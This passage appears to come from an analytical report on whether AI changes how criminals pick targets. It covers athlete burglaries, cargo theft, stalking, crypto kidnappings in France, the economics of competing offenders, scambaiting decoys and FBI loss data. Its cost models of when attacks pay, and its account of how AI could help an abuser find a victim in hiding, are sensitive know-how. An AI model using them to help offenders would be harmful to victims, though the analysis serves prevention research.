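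The US authorities want Chile to extradite two men linked to burglaries at the homes of the American football players Patrick Mahomes and Travis Kelce, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Was Behind the Burglaries at Travis Kelce and Patrick Mahomes' Homes?* (2026). In August 2026 burglars broke into the Texas home of another football player, CeeDee Lamb, while he was at a training camp in California. Police received reports that items worth hundreds of thousands of dollars were stolen (Freemon and Anglin, 2026, *Cowboys' CeeDee Lamb has thousands stolen from Fairview home*).

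None of this required AI. Leagues publish their schedules months ahead, so a burglar can learn from one schedule when every player on a team will be away. The National Football League and the National Basketball Association together have only about 2,100 players, and newspapers report their salaries. The crews also predate capable language models. Perfil's *Turismo delictivo* (2026) reports that groups who pose as tourists and rob athletes and celebrities have worried the US authorities for almost a decade.

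The same article describes burglary as a trade that members teach to relatives and friends. A US detective who investigated the groups for years said they had no bosses and worked like a franchise, according to Perfil's *La estructura de las bandas de chilenos dedicadas al "turismo delictivo"* (2026). If recruits have to learn from people they trust, the number of trained crews will probably limit these burglaries more than the number of known targets.

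AI could extend the method to people who are rich but not famous, such as a surgeon whose family posts pictures from a ski resort. Because of travel costs, only people with enough valuables would be worth targeting. Suppose a trip costs a crew $15,000 and the crew can sell stolen jewellery for 20% of its value. One house with $1 million in jewellery would bring in $200,000. If each house held $10,000 in jewellery, the crew would have to burgle eight to make any profit, and each burglary would add to the risk of arrest.

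Freight thieves have more to gain from information, because a trailer full of computer parts looks much like one full of bottled water. CargoNet, a company that collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada, counted about 2,650 confirmed thefts in 2025, 18% more than in 2024. The average value per theft rose from about $202,000 to $274,000, and estimated losses rose about 60%, to nearly $725 million. Roughly two-thirds of that growth came from the higher value per theft and one-third from the larger number of thefts.

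Better-chosen targets would produce this pattern, but rising prices may explain some of it, and thieves could have improved their choices without AI. Many now pose as haulage companies so that a shipper or broker hands them the load. AI can help them by sorting freight listings and producing convincing paperwork. They still need a truck, a driver, somewhere to unload and a buyer for the goods, so they may prefer the loads that are easiest to sell to the most valuable ones.

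### Stalking and abuse by partners

Stalkers and abusive partners have already chosen their victim, so a ranking of strangers is useless to them. But they may spend a lot of time finding and watching that person.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people aged 16 or over were stalked in 2019. Most victims know the stalker. In a 2010 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of female victims and about two-fifths of male victims said a current or former partner had stalked them.

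Many abusers already have ways to follow a partner, such as knowing her passwords, paying the phone bill or sharing custody of the children. When National Public Radio surveyed more than 70 US domestic violence shelters in 2014, 85% said they were helping victims whose abusers had tracked them by GPS, and 75% were helping victims whose abusers had listened in on them remotely. These are shares of shelters, not victims, and a shelter would count if it had a single such client. Still, shelters were familiar with this kind of surveillance long before AI could contribute much to it.

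In stalking, AI probably makes the most difference after the victim has left. A woman who has moved to another town and opened accounts under a new name is protected partly by the work it would take to find her. A fraudster would not spend $4 to identify an account that might belong to anybody, but an obsessed former husband might spend hundreds of dollars and many evenings looking for one person. He also already knows how she writes, who her friends are and what she likes. Automated searches that fail to identify most strangers could therefore succeed more often for him.

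Monitoring a victim may also take less time. A hidden app can record more messages, calls and locations than an abuser has time to go through, and a model could summarise them or pick out any mention of a lawyer or a new address. The model's mistakes could be dangerous, because an abuser might act on a false report of an affair or turn up at the home of a woman the model has misidentified as his former wife.

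A stalker has no stolen goods to sell and no money to launder. If the victim is in hiding, finding her can be the main obstacle, so an easier search could lead directly to violence. Travel, court orders and the threat of arrest remain obstacles, but some abusers are not deterred by any of them. Easier searching might also lead some stalkers to keep looking when they would otherwise have given up.

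Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Police records would be a poor source, because fewer than a third of the victims in the 2019 estimate reported the stalking to the police. Shelters and victim-support services are more likely to notice an increase, particularly if they record how abusers found victims who had moved.

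## Kidnapping and home invasion of cryptocurrency holders

A street robber gets whatever the victim is carrying, but a robber who forces somebody to transfer cryptocurrency may get their savings. People in the industry call this a wrench attack, after a webcomic joke that a $5 wrench would get past strong encryption more easily than a supercomputer. The attackers usually break into the victim's home or kidnap the victim or a relative.

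Many people hold cryptocurrency in wallets they control themselves. Olejnik explains in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that whoever has the key can move the money quickly without going through a bank. A bank might question a large transfer or reverse it later, but most cryptocurrency transfers are final.

Anyone can look up the balance of a bitcoin address, but the public record doesn't name the owner. An attacker needs to know who holds a large sum and where they live. Exchanges, accountants and tax offices may know this, but few other people do. Attackers cannot try every house in a street, because each attempt needs several people and risks a long prison sentence. Information therefore matters far more in this crime than in ordinary burglary or robbery.

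### Counting the attacks

According to *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers* (Moyo, 2026), Chainalysis counted 46 attacks worldwide up to late June 2026. Victims paid in 12 of them and lost more than $30 million. The security company CertiK (2026) counted 52 in the first half of the year, up from 39 a year earlier. Both companies rely on publicly known cases, so their totals are close.

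CertiK and Chainalysis report different dollar totals because they measure different things. CertiK's $124 million includes unpaid ransoms and money that the authorities froze or recovered. Chainalysis's total is $107 million when it includes failed demands and recovered funds.

France had well over half of the attacks in both counts. French officials count many more than either company because they also know about attacks that never became public.

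| Source | Attacks in France, 2025 | Attacks in France, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 19 | 30 by mid-year |
| CertiK | 20 | 33 by mid-year |
| French judicial police | About 30 | 41 by mid-April |
| French interior minister | 45 | 77 by mid-year |

CertiK treats the minister's count of 45 as covering the first half of 2025, while other accounts give it as the total for the year. The full-year reading fits the other counts better. It implies that attacks in 2026 were running at 3.4 times the 2025 pace, close to the 3.2 times in Chainalysis's figures and the 3.3 times in CertiK's. The half-year reading implies 1.7 times.

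Bossa (2026), in *135e affaire du genre*, reports a newer total from France's national organised-crime prosecutors, who had counted 135 kidnappings and attempted kidnappings by September. The article gives no starting date for the count, but the minister's two figures add up to 122, so the 135 probably covers more than one year. The article also cites a parliamentary question that put the 2025 total at about 60, so the official counts remain unsettled.

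The attacks may have slowed during 2026. CertiK recorded 15 worldwide in January and three in June, though some later attacks may not be publicly known yet.

### What leaked and what is only alleged

Commentators often link the French attacks to stolen customer data. The oldest of these leaks came from Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. Hackers took its customer records in 2020, and somebody then published the names, home addresses and telephone numbers of about 270,000 customers. The list shows who bought a device but not how much they kept on it, and many buyers must have moved since. Crystal Intelligence's *France's crypto crime* (2026) also points to a breach at Global-e, which processes orders for Ledger.

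In January 2026 Waltio, which helps people report cryptocurrency taxes, disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users. Tax records could be much more useful to an attacker than a list of purchases, because they can show how much cryptocurrency someone holds. CertiK's *2026 Wrench Attacks Overview* (2026) states that several sources have linked such leaks to the kidnappings, but it does not identify the sources or any specific attack.

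In the most serious allegation, prosecutors accuse a tax official in Bobigny, outside Paris, of selling confidential information about cryptocurrency investors to criminals. Investigators found that someone had used her workstation to search for such investors, according to IMI Daily's *French Tax Official Sold Cryptocurrency Investor Data to Criminal Networks*. She has been in custody since June 2025, and a court has refused to release her. The headline presents the sale as fact, but the article describes only an accusation. One of the charges is complicity in violence against a public official, so the case isn't only about cryptocurrency.

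The sums seem to have been small. CryptoSlate's *Insiders sell government crypto database to violent home invaders* reports that bank transfers connected to one suspect ranged from €15 to €5,000. Even €5,000 would be cheap for a reliable record of somebody's name, address and holdings. The Coinbase insiders allegedly received $200 for a photograph of one account.

Chainalysis considers the tax data the most likely cause of the French surge, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). It notes that the monthly rate of attacks more than doubled after January 2026, when the authorities made the tax case public and Waltio disclosed its breach. This timing is weak evidence that the tax official's alleged thefts caused the surge, because they took place in 2024 and she had been in custody for six months when it began. Criminals could have resold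 the files, or the news could have given other criminals the idea. The timing fits the Waltio breach better, but a company may disclose a breach long after it happens.

The breaches at Ledger and Waltio are established, while the sale of tax records is alleged. CertiK concludes that it cannot determine from its data how often attackers used information from insiders.

### The police memo and badly chosen victims

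A confidential French police memo from January 2026 describes something less orderly than attackers working from good data, most of whose victims should have had money to give them. The memo, which CoinGeek summarises from a report in Le Parisien, covers about 40 kidnappings and hostage-takings between July 2023 and December 2025. The organisers are often abroad and direct recruiters in France, who hire people under 30, many already known to the police for theft, violence or drug offences.

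In more than half of the cases, the attackers specifically targeted cryptocurrency holders or people who worked in the sector. Most of these victims were men aged 20 to 35, and the attackers often found them through social media, where the victims showed off their wealth. Some of the other victims had no connection with cryptocurrency, but the attackers wanted them to pay a debt with it.

Attackers have made serious mistakes in choosing targets. In January 2026 three men tortured a 74-year-old for 16 hours to get $3.5 million from his son, and gave up when they learned that the son was not a cryptocurrency trader (Garcia, 2026, *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault*). In September a gang looking for somebody who used to work in the cryptocurrency industry held a family near Lens (Rahmoune, 2026, *Crypto : une famille séquestrée dans le Pas-de-Calais pour obtenir une rançon*). Police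 officials said in April that attackers sometimes identify the target only at the last moment (Crypto News Live, 2026, *France's Crypto Kidnapping Wave Is Tied to State Data Leaks*).

The share of attacks that ended in payment fell from 67% in 2024 to 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026. Chainalysis attributes the fall to the French wave, which it calls more indiscriminate than earlier, carefully researched attacks. This is somewhat at odds with its view that stolen tax files caused the wave. Both could be true if the leaks gave many more criminals a name and an address but seldom a reliable, current figure for what the person owned.

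Better information would probably raise the success rate. If the 2024 rate still applied, 31 of the 46 attacks in 2026 would have ended in payment instead of 12. That is likely to be an upper limit, because the police are better prepared now and because failed attacks get more publicity than in 2024, which makes the fall in the success rate look steeper than it was.

Attacks on well-chosen victims can fail. David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, was an obvious target. Kidnappers took him and his wife in January 2025, cut off one of his fingers and demanded €10 million. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* (2026) says that 230 members of a French police tactical unit took part in the 48-hour search that ended in his rescue, and that ten suspects were charged. In February 2026 a home invasion aimed at the head of Binance France, part of a large cryptocurrency exchange, also failed.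 Famous victims are easy to identify, but attacking them brings a much larger police response.

### Why organisers can afford mistakes

Herley's model helps explain why attackers choose victims so poorly. CertiK describes teams of three to five amateurs who don't know one another and work for a few thousand dollars, hired by recruiters. Suppose an organiser spends $20,000 on each attempt, paying four recruits $3,000 each and spending $8,000 on everything else. At the 2026 success rate, the organiser would spend about $77,000 for each victim who paid.

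The average payment was about $2.5 million, but one British victim lost about $24 million in March. If Chainalysis counted that case, the other 11 payments averaged a little over $500,000. Doubling the success rate would save the organiser about $38,000 per payment, which is small compared with either average. Torturing the wrong family costs the organiser only $20,000, while the recruits risk prison and the victims suffer the violence. An offender whose attacks cost so little will set a low cut-off and attack people who are unlikely to have anything.

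Some groups may misjudge even this. Investigators in Toulouse opened ten cases in 2026 in which the attackers took only €68,000 in total, according to Cedar News' *Explosion des "crypto-rapts"* (2026). The average of €6,800 per case would not have covered the assumed costs. The police may not have recorded every payment, but CertiK had already noticed in 2025 that attackers were targeting people with modest holdings simply because they were known to own cryptocurrency.

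### Other explanations for the surge

Rising prices make every holder a more valuable target, and the number of attacks has historically followed the total value of the market (TodayOnChain's *Wrench Attacks Against Crypto Holders Are Rising and More Violent*). During an earlier market peak in 2021, Jameson Lopp, an early bitcoin user who keeps a list of attacks, counted a record 36, according to Cointelegraph. In CertiK's figures, attacks in France rose from 10 in the first half of 2025 to 33 in the first half of 2026, while those elsewhere fell from 29 to 19. Because prices are the same everywhere, the cause of the increase must have been mostly specific to France.

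The same comparison counts against one of the explanations in DL News' *Crypto wrench attacks to surge following a violent 2025* (2026), that attacks are rising because more people own cryptocurrency. Displays of wealth help explain who becomes a victim, but they do less to explain the timing of the rise, since people were posting pictures of their cars and watches long before 2026.

Imitation is a more convincing explanation than leaks. French criminals learned from news of the Balland kidnapping that there were cryptocurrency holders to target and how much a gang might demand. There were then more attacks and fewer payments, as one would expect from copycats with little preparation. The attacks also spread from the Paris region to Toulouse, Nantes and small towns that had never had one. Copycats could still have found names in leaked data. The two explanations are difficult to separate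 because the press reported leaks and kidnappings together.

France's lead may also partly reflect more thorough reporting. CertiK notes that many European attacks receive extensive press coverage, often with court documents or police statements, which makes them easier to verify than attacks in places with less reporting. But French reporting would have to have changed a great deal within a year to explain a threefold rise.

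### Little sign of AI

Nobody appears to have documented an attack in which AI chose the victim. CertiK's report on the first half of 2026 discusses at length how attackers find people, including through leaks, insiders, social media and public records, but does not mention AI. The company's report on 2025 mentions AI only in a forecast that criminals will fake videos of kidnapped relatives and use software to run thousands of false relationships.

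The lack of evidence that AI was used isn't conclusive, because the organisers choose the victims, often from abroad, and using a language model to sort a stolen file would leave no trace at the victim's house. But AI tools are available in many countries and the surge was confined to France, so access to them probably doesn't explain it. Organisers would also have little need for a model if the file already listed names, addresses and balances.

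Reducing the cost of researching these victims to a few dollars changes little, because an organiser who hopes for $500,000 can already afford to pay a person for several days' research. AI could matter more by finding holders who appear in no leaked file, such as those who have discussed their fortune under a pseudonym that an agent like Lermen's could link to a real name. Models might also update old records or rule out people who have sold their holdings. That would spare some families a mistaken attack, but a larger share of the remaining victims would have something to hand over.

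### Recruits, arrests and traceable money

Recruits seem easy to replace. CertiK's count dipped in February 2026 after police operations across Europe in late January, but rose again in March. The arrest of a suspected organiser in Morocco in June 2025 didn't bring a lasting fall either. Organisers don't have to be free or abroad. In September 2026 French gendarmes detained four people suspected of ordering attacks, three of whom had allegedly run the network from their prison cells (Loupia, 2026, *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies*).

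The recruits run a very high risk of arrest. By mid-2026 the French authorities had made about 200 arrests, or roughly 2.6 for each of the 77 attacks the minister counted, though some arrests must relate to earlier cases. They had charged 88 people and were holding 75 before trial. In The Hague, by contrast, the police solved 7% of residential burglaries. Punishment can be slow, which may weaken its effect on young recruits. Police detained seven suspects in November over an attack in January near Le Mans, in which five men held a couple and their three children for 40 minutes (Loupia, 2026, *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto*). If arrests eventually make recruits scarce or expensive, organisers will have a stronger reason to choose victims carefully.

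Attackers must also keep what they steal. Cryptocurrency transfers leave a public trail, and some attackers send the money straight to an exchange that knows its customers' names and can freeze their funds. Muncaster (2026), in *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*, reports that more experienced groups avoid such exchanges and that one used a laundering service associated with drug cartels. In Malaysia, the authorities recovered $2.46 million of the $3 million in stablecoin that a family paid kidnappers in April 2026. The thieves who took $24 million from the British victim moved it through several networks and converted it into Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom.

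## How rival offenders and defenders change the return

The offender in the earlier worked examples had a million people to pick from and no competition. Real offenders compete with rivals for the same victims' money, and banks, police and researchers try to make them choose the wrong targets. Both reduce what better targeting is worth.

### When rivals use the same ranking

Working alone, the offender whose score has an AUC of 0.99 and whose attacks cost $20 each targets 676 viable people and about 2,300 others. If several offenders have the same score and each viable person pays only the first one to reach them, the rest lose $20 on that person. Every offender also loses $20 on each of the same 2,300 or so people who never pay.

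| Offenders using the score | Profit for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $224,400 |
| 2 | $82,400 |
| 4 | $11,500 |
| 5 | Loss of $2,700 |

An offender who improved from an AUC of 0.9 to 0.99 while nobody else did would gain about $204,000. If three rivals also had the better score, each of the four would make $11,500, less than the $20,300 that one offender made alone with the weaker score. Victims lose the same total in every row. Offenders would not keep losing money, so some would leave or approach fewer people. Even so, an estimate based on one offender with a new tool overstates what the tool will earn once it is common.

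Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, went further and argued that phishers shrink the total they compete for. They borrowed a model of open fishing grounds, where nobody owns the fish and boats keep arriving as long as fishing pays better than other work. Like fish, the money that phishers can steal replenishes slowly. Each theft removes some of it and puts more out of reach, because victims change their passwords and become more careful. So as phishers put in more effort, their total takings rise to a peak and then fall.

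Invented figures show what a cheaper method does in this model. Suppose phishers steal $100 an hour, minus one dollar for every thousand hours they work in total each year. If an hour costs them $20, mostly in wages they could earn elsewhere, newcomers arrive until the total reaches 80,000 hours, and together they steal $1.6 million a year. A tool that halves the cost gives its first users a profit of $10 an hour. That profit attracts more effort until the total reaches 90,000 hours and an hour brings in $10. The phishers now steal $900,000 a year, although people receive more phishing than before.

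The evidence for this was rough. Herley and Florêncio estimated that US phishing victims lost $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure. Divided among the 113,000 participants whom other researchers had counted in an online criminal market, that comes to about $540 each. They used the median loss of $200 because they thought a few exaggerated answers had inflated the survey's average of $886. With the average, the total would be about $270 million and each share about $2,400, which is still a low income. Herley said in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that low-skill jobs pay low-skill wages.

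Offenders don't seem to have depleted the pool of victims for investment fraud. Reported US losses rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). This is consistent with the model if something keeps newcomers out, and the labour required for long conversations with victims has probably done so. If language models remove that barrier, more offenders will compete for the same savings.

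Many of the best victims would have no money left for offenders who arrived late. Offenders keep going until the victim runs out of money or discovers the fraud, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results*. In frauds that take small sums, however, one offender's success can show another whom to approach, since most people who paid the mail frauds described earlier paid more than once.

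### Decoys and the cost of wasted time

Herley suggested that defenders could also lower the density of viable targets by giving offenders plausible false positives, who look viable but will never pay. This works best when viable targets are already rare. With an AUC of 0.9 and a gain 20 times the attack cost, lowering the density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the number of victims 45-fold, while lowering it from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces the number about 3,500-fold.

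In the worked example with an AUC of 0.9 and a cost of $20 per attack, about 1,000 decoys that looked like good prospects would wipe out the offender's $20,300 profit. But this depends on the offender's time being expensive. If a language model holds each conversation for two cents, the offender makes $382,500, and defenders would need about 19 million decoys in a population of one million to eliminate that profit. They would also have to pay for a model to play each decoy. Decoys that only waste time are therefore much less effective against automated offenders.

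A decoy can still get an offender to reveal the details of the account where victims are supposed to send money. Defenders can then report the account to its bank, which may deprive the offender of a scarce resource.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models this contest as a game. A scammer talks to a target, either a real victim or an automated decoy. The scammer wins the target's trust, tells a story, asks for money and then gives the payment details. The decoy tries to reach that last stage, while the scammer tries to spot decoys and drop them.

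The scammer starts with a belief, p, that the other person is a real victim. It equals the true share of victims among the people contacted, which the model assumes the scammer knows. Each exchange then produces a green, yellow or red signal. Before any adjustment for what the person says, victims produce green 70% of the time, yellow 25% and red 5%, while decoys produce green 20%, yellow 50% and red 30%. The scammer updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

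new p = p × P(signal | victim) / [p × P(signal | victim) + (1 − p) × P(signal | decoy)]

If 30% of the people are decoys, the scammer starts out 70% sure that a target is a real victim. A green signal raises that to 89%, a yellow one lowers it to 54%, and a red one lowers it to 28%. Decoys that press for account details produce more red signals.

In the model, the scammer gains 100 points for a payment, loses 5 for each turn with a decoy and loses 20 for abandoning a conversation. Satyam and colleagues worked out each side's best strategy and simulated 2,000 conversations at each setting. When 30% of targets were decoys, the scammer gained an average of 53 points per real victim and lost an average of 32 per decoy, for an average gain of 28 per conversation. At that setting, the decoys obtained account details in 23% of their conversations.

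As the share of decoys rose, the scammer gave up more often, and the average profit turned negative when between 55% and 60% of the people were decoys. Decoys collected the most account details when their share was about 45%, because above that level the scammer left too soon. Across most of the range of decoy shares, the scammer still got money from about half of the real victims contacted.

The researchers then simulated whole campaigns. The scammer started with 50 mule accounts, lost one whenever a decoy obtained its details, and could not replace them. The defenders had 1,000 email identities to lose. The scammer ran out first in all 16 runs. Making conversation eight times cheaper raised the scammer's profit per conversation from 29 to 40 points. But the scammer also stayed longer with decoys and ran out of accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758, so total profit hardly changed.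 Contacting eight times as many people, with the same number of decoys among them, raised total profit about sevenfold. Automation therefore helps the scammer more by letting them reach many more people than by making each conversation cheaper.

These results depend heavily on assumptions. Satyam and colleagues chose the signal probabilities themselves and loosely fitted two of the costs to data from a real system. They warn that the thresholds describe their baseline settings and are not forecasts.

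The cost of time matters most. Each turn with a decoy costs the scammer 5% of a successful payment, while a whole conversation in Squire's furniture test cost about 0.02%. If a decoy cost the scammer an eighth as much, the averages above suggest that scamming would stay profitable until about 93% of contacts were decoys. This calculation is rough. At the original cost, it gives a threshold of 62%, slightly above the simulated one.

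The model also omits the cost of losing an account from the scammer's profit. If each lost account cost as much as one payment, as it might when a mule handles only one transfer, the scammer with cheap conversation would start losing money at about 60% decoys. Decoys can therefore still hurt automated offenders, mainly by exposing their accounts.

Satyam and colleagues conclude that the decoys have the advantage if both sides improve at the same pace. But in that comparison, the decoys' skill at imitating victims exceeds the scammer's skill at detecting them at every step after the start, by as much as 0.25 on scales from 0 to 1. It is also unclear whether the same gain is equally hard to achieve on both scales. When only the scammer improves, the decoys' success rate falls from 23% to as little as 2%.

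Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, used decoys to start 2,638 conversations with real scammers and obtained mule account details in 466 of them (18%), or 32% of those in which the scammer replied. Getting the details took about ten turns on average. At the 18% rate, learning the details of 50 accounts would take about 280 conversations, or more if some accounts came up twice.

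The benefit of decoys depends on how quickly banks act and how easily offenders find new accounts. They are probably less useful against investment fraud, because 72% of incidents involved cryptocurrency, according to ASIS International, and creating a new wallet address costs almost nothing.

### Warning victims and freezing accounts

Police can also search for victims. In January 2024 the FBI launched Operation Level Up to find victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment frauds. Agents find them through social media and public records of cryptocurrency transactions, then telephone them, according to TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes proactively calling victims*. In 2025 the FBI notified 3,780 people, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. It estimates that the calls saved them $225.9 million, or about $60,000 each. One person had been about to sell a house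 to invest $500,000.

These calls make it harder to extract money after the offender has done the work of winning the victim's trust, so the offender loses both that work and the payments still to come. When conversation takes little effort, the lost work matters less, but the lost payments matter just as much. The savings are uncertain because nobody can observe what the victims would have sent, and they equal only about 3% of the $7.2 billion that people reported losing to this fraud in 2025. The Justice Department (2026) has since published larger totals for Operation Blackout, a wider FBI campaign against scam centres, which it says has warned more than 11,000 people and prevented over $690 million in losses.

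Calling victims takes agents' time, and the victims have reason to be suspicious. ASIS International reports that fraudsters offering to recover lost money have posed as staff of the FBI's complaint centre.

Freezing accounts makes it harder for thieves to cash out. In 2025 an FBI team worked with banks on 3,900 thefts and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. One freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from a house buyer in Missouri. The next month an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank warned the sending bank, which recalled the money. A decoy that exposed such an account early enough could also prevent the first loss.

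Freezes help less with investment fraud, whose victims often pay in cryptocurrency and notice late. Only 64 of the team's 642 cases involving people aged 60 or over were investment fraud.

### Restricting data

Limits on the data that companies may sell or keep make targeting more expensive, so they help most when targeting is a large part of the offender's costs. In the mail fraud that took $20 from each buyer, names cost 8.5 cents each, and about one recipient in 33 had to pay for the mailing to break even. If restrictions raised the price of a name tenfold, one in 14 would have to pay. The higher price would hardly affect a call centre that already pays $1,000 for each depositor.

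Banning the sale of records that show who has paid fraudsters would probably achieve more than a general limit on selling names and ages. AI can reconstruct much of an ordinary profile from public pages for a few dollars, but those pages rarely show past payments to fraudsters. Other offenders don't need data brokers. According to the FBI's *Investment Fraud Scheme Involving Cryptocurrency and Travel to Europe* (2026), criminals posing as European venture capitalists find American start-ups through investment websites and conferences.

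Keeping less data matters most when a leak could expose people to violence. Ledger needed its customers' home addresses to deliver their devices, but if it had deleted the addresses soon after delivery, the 2020 theft would have exposed far fewer people. Deleting records now does not remove the copies that criminals already have, and tax offices need to keep their records.

### Whether offenders go elsewhere

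When cash-out is the limiting stage, protecting a few people mostly moves the harm to others, because the offender can choose new victims. The offender in the earlier example, who could cash out only 50 thefts a month, would still have hundreds of viable targets if a privacy law hid 50 others. But closing accounts that would have handled five thefts would prevent those five, at least until the offender replaced the accounts.

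Offenders can also change their methods. In 2025, the FBI's freezing team handled more account takeovers, in which thieves may send money to 50 or more accounts at several banks at once. Splitting the money makes it harder to freeze. Other fraudsters send couriers to collect gold or cash from victims. About 725 people reported losing $312 million this way, an average of $430,000 each. These methods may have spread because they pay well rather than because banks blocked the alternatives. Couriers also expose fraudsters to a risk of arrest that bank transfers do not.

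Between 2023 and 2025, complaints to the FBI rose in nine of the ten largest categories. Only phishing fell, from about 299,000 to 192,000. This looks more like growth in crime than displacement, in which some crimes would become less common as offenders moved to others. People may also have become more willing to report crimes.

In Herley and Florêncio's model, offenders with good alternatives leave first when returns fall. People with few other ways to earn money would accept much lower returns, and the trafficked workers in scam compounds cannot choose to leave.

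Enforcement may also push fraudsters towards victims in other countries. Between March and November 2026, US prosecutors took action against more than 800 defendants, and American officials helped with raids in over ten countries, according to the Justice Department. If more fraudsters avoid Americans, as the call centres in the leak already did, US complaints could fall while people in other countries receive more of the calls.

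## How much harm to expect from each crime

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), up from just over $12 billion. The two totals overlap because the FBI's complaint centre shares its data with the FTC, so adding them would count many losses twice. Neither total is much help in estimating harm from burglary, robbery or kidnapping.

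The FBI's figures for each type of crime are more useful than its total. If labour limits the scale of a fraud, better targeting should mainly raise the average loss, while reducing the labour each conversation takes should mainly raise the number of victims. The table compares 2025 with 2024.

| Crime type | Reported losses, 2025 | Change in complaints | Change in average loss | Share of losses tagged AI-related |
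|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | +52% | −14% | 7.3% |
| Business payment fraud | $3.05 billion | +16% | −5% | 1.0% |
| Romance fraud | $929 million | +29% | +7% | 2.0% |
| Advance-fee fraud | $156 million | +9% | +40% | 1.1% |
| Extortion | $122 million | +3% | −17% | 2.4% |

Reported investment-fraud losses grew because more people complained, while the average loss fell. That looks more like extra capacity to commit fraud than better selection of victims. Among people aged 60 and over, however, the average loss rose 7% to about $208,000, and their share of all investment-fraud losses went from 28% to 41% in one year. Better selection of wealthy victims would produce this pattern, but part of the shift could come from more complainants giving their age, which is optional.

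Business payment fraud grew in 2025 after not growing in 2024. More firms and individuals complained, and their average loss was slightly smaller, as one would expect if easier research on targets made small companies worth attacking. The change is small enough that it could have other causes.

### A British comparison

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the trade body for British banks, puts payment fraud losses at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4%. Cases rose 11% to 4.06 million, averaging about £315 each. Each defrauded card or account counts as a case, so one person can have several. Losses from payments customers did not authorise fell 5%, while losses from payments fraudsters persuaded them to make rose 19% to £576.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*.

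Investment, romance and purchase scams reached record highs in Britain, but losses to invoice fraud and to fraudsters posing as chief executives fell to record lows. American losses to the same kinds of business fraud rose 10%. Criminals in both countries can use the same AI models, so the difference is probably due to how banks and companies check payments.

Attempts also grew much faster than losses. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection and contributed a foreword to the UK Finance report, counted 62% more attempted scams at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Reported money-mule activity rose only 16%, close to the 19% rise in losses from payments that victims made themselves. This fits the idea that payment checks and the supply of mule accounts limit fraud more than the supply of targets does. The evidence is rough because BioCatch covers fewer institutions than UK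 Finance and may have become better at spotting attempts.

### What victims do not report

Most fraud victims never complain. The FTC (2025) cites research in which only 4.8% of people defrauded by mass-market schemes had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* gives a range of 2% to 6.7%. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimated that fraud cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is about 15 times the reported losses, roughly what a 6.7% reporting rate would imply.

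The estimate could be far too high if people who lose large sums are more likely to complain. Suppose 100 people lose $1,000 each and one person loses $100,000, for a true total of $200,000. If five of the 100 complain, and so does the person with the large loss, the recorded total is $105,000. Multiplying it by 20, on the assumption that 5% of all losses are reported, gives $2.1 million, more than ten times the true total. A few large losses make up much of the total in the official figures, so the estimate depends most on the reporting rate for those victims, which nobody knows well.

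Ransomware figures, by contrast, understate the harm. The FBI recorded only $32 million of ransomware losses in 2025. That total excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, as well as losses that companies don't report or report directly to an FBI field office. Leaked messages from the Silent Ransom Group suggest that this gang alone took $207 million in six months.

Money lost is also a poor measure of the harm some crimes do. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of blackmail over sexual images in 2025. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 of them and lost an average of $115, so ranking crimes by dollars lost would put one that has led to suicides near the bottom.

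### What the AI tag measures

The FBI tagged $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses, or 4.3%, as AI-related. The tag means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of the tagged losses.

Victims often cannot tell whether a model wrote the messages they received, and the FBI acknowledges that many do not realise how far AI was involved. They are even less likely to know whether a model chose them as targets. Only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and no losses were recorded for those 16.

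The tag can also overcount. A complaint about a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI would presumably be tagged even if the fraudsters used no AI. People whose investment-fraud complaints mentioned AI lost about $145,000 on average, compared with $117,000 for the rest, but people who lose more may also look harder for an explanation and so be more likely to mention AI. Even a perfect tag would not measure uplift, because a fraudster who used AI might have stolen the same money without it.

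The tag's weaknesses carry over into larger estimates. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's total by about seven and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which equals the $893 million in tagged losses multiplied by the same factor. The press release describes the $6.3 billion as additional to the other losses, but the FBI applies the tag to complaints it has already counted under a crime type.

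### Crime by crime

Every entry in the next table is a judgement. The percentages for investment fraud, business payment fraud and ordinary burglary come from the worked examples in earlier sections, and the others are guesses.

| Crime | Limiting stage | Targeting's share of cost | Likely effect of cheaper targeting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance and investment fraud | Labour, then specialists who get the money | 10–25% | Larger losses per victim | Moderate |
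| Small advance-fee fraud | Accounts on platforms | Under 10% | Little change | Weak |
| Personalised phishing | Cash-out | High per email, low per completed theft | More stolen passwords, fewer extra thefts | Good on clicks, weak on money |
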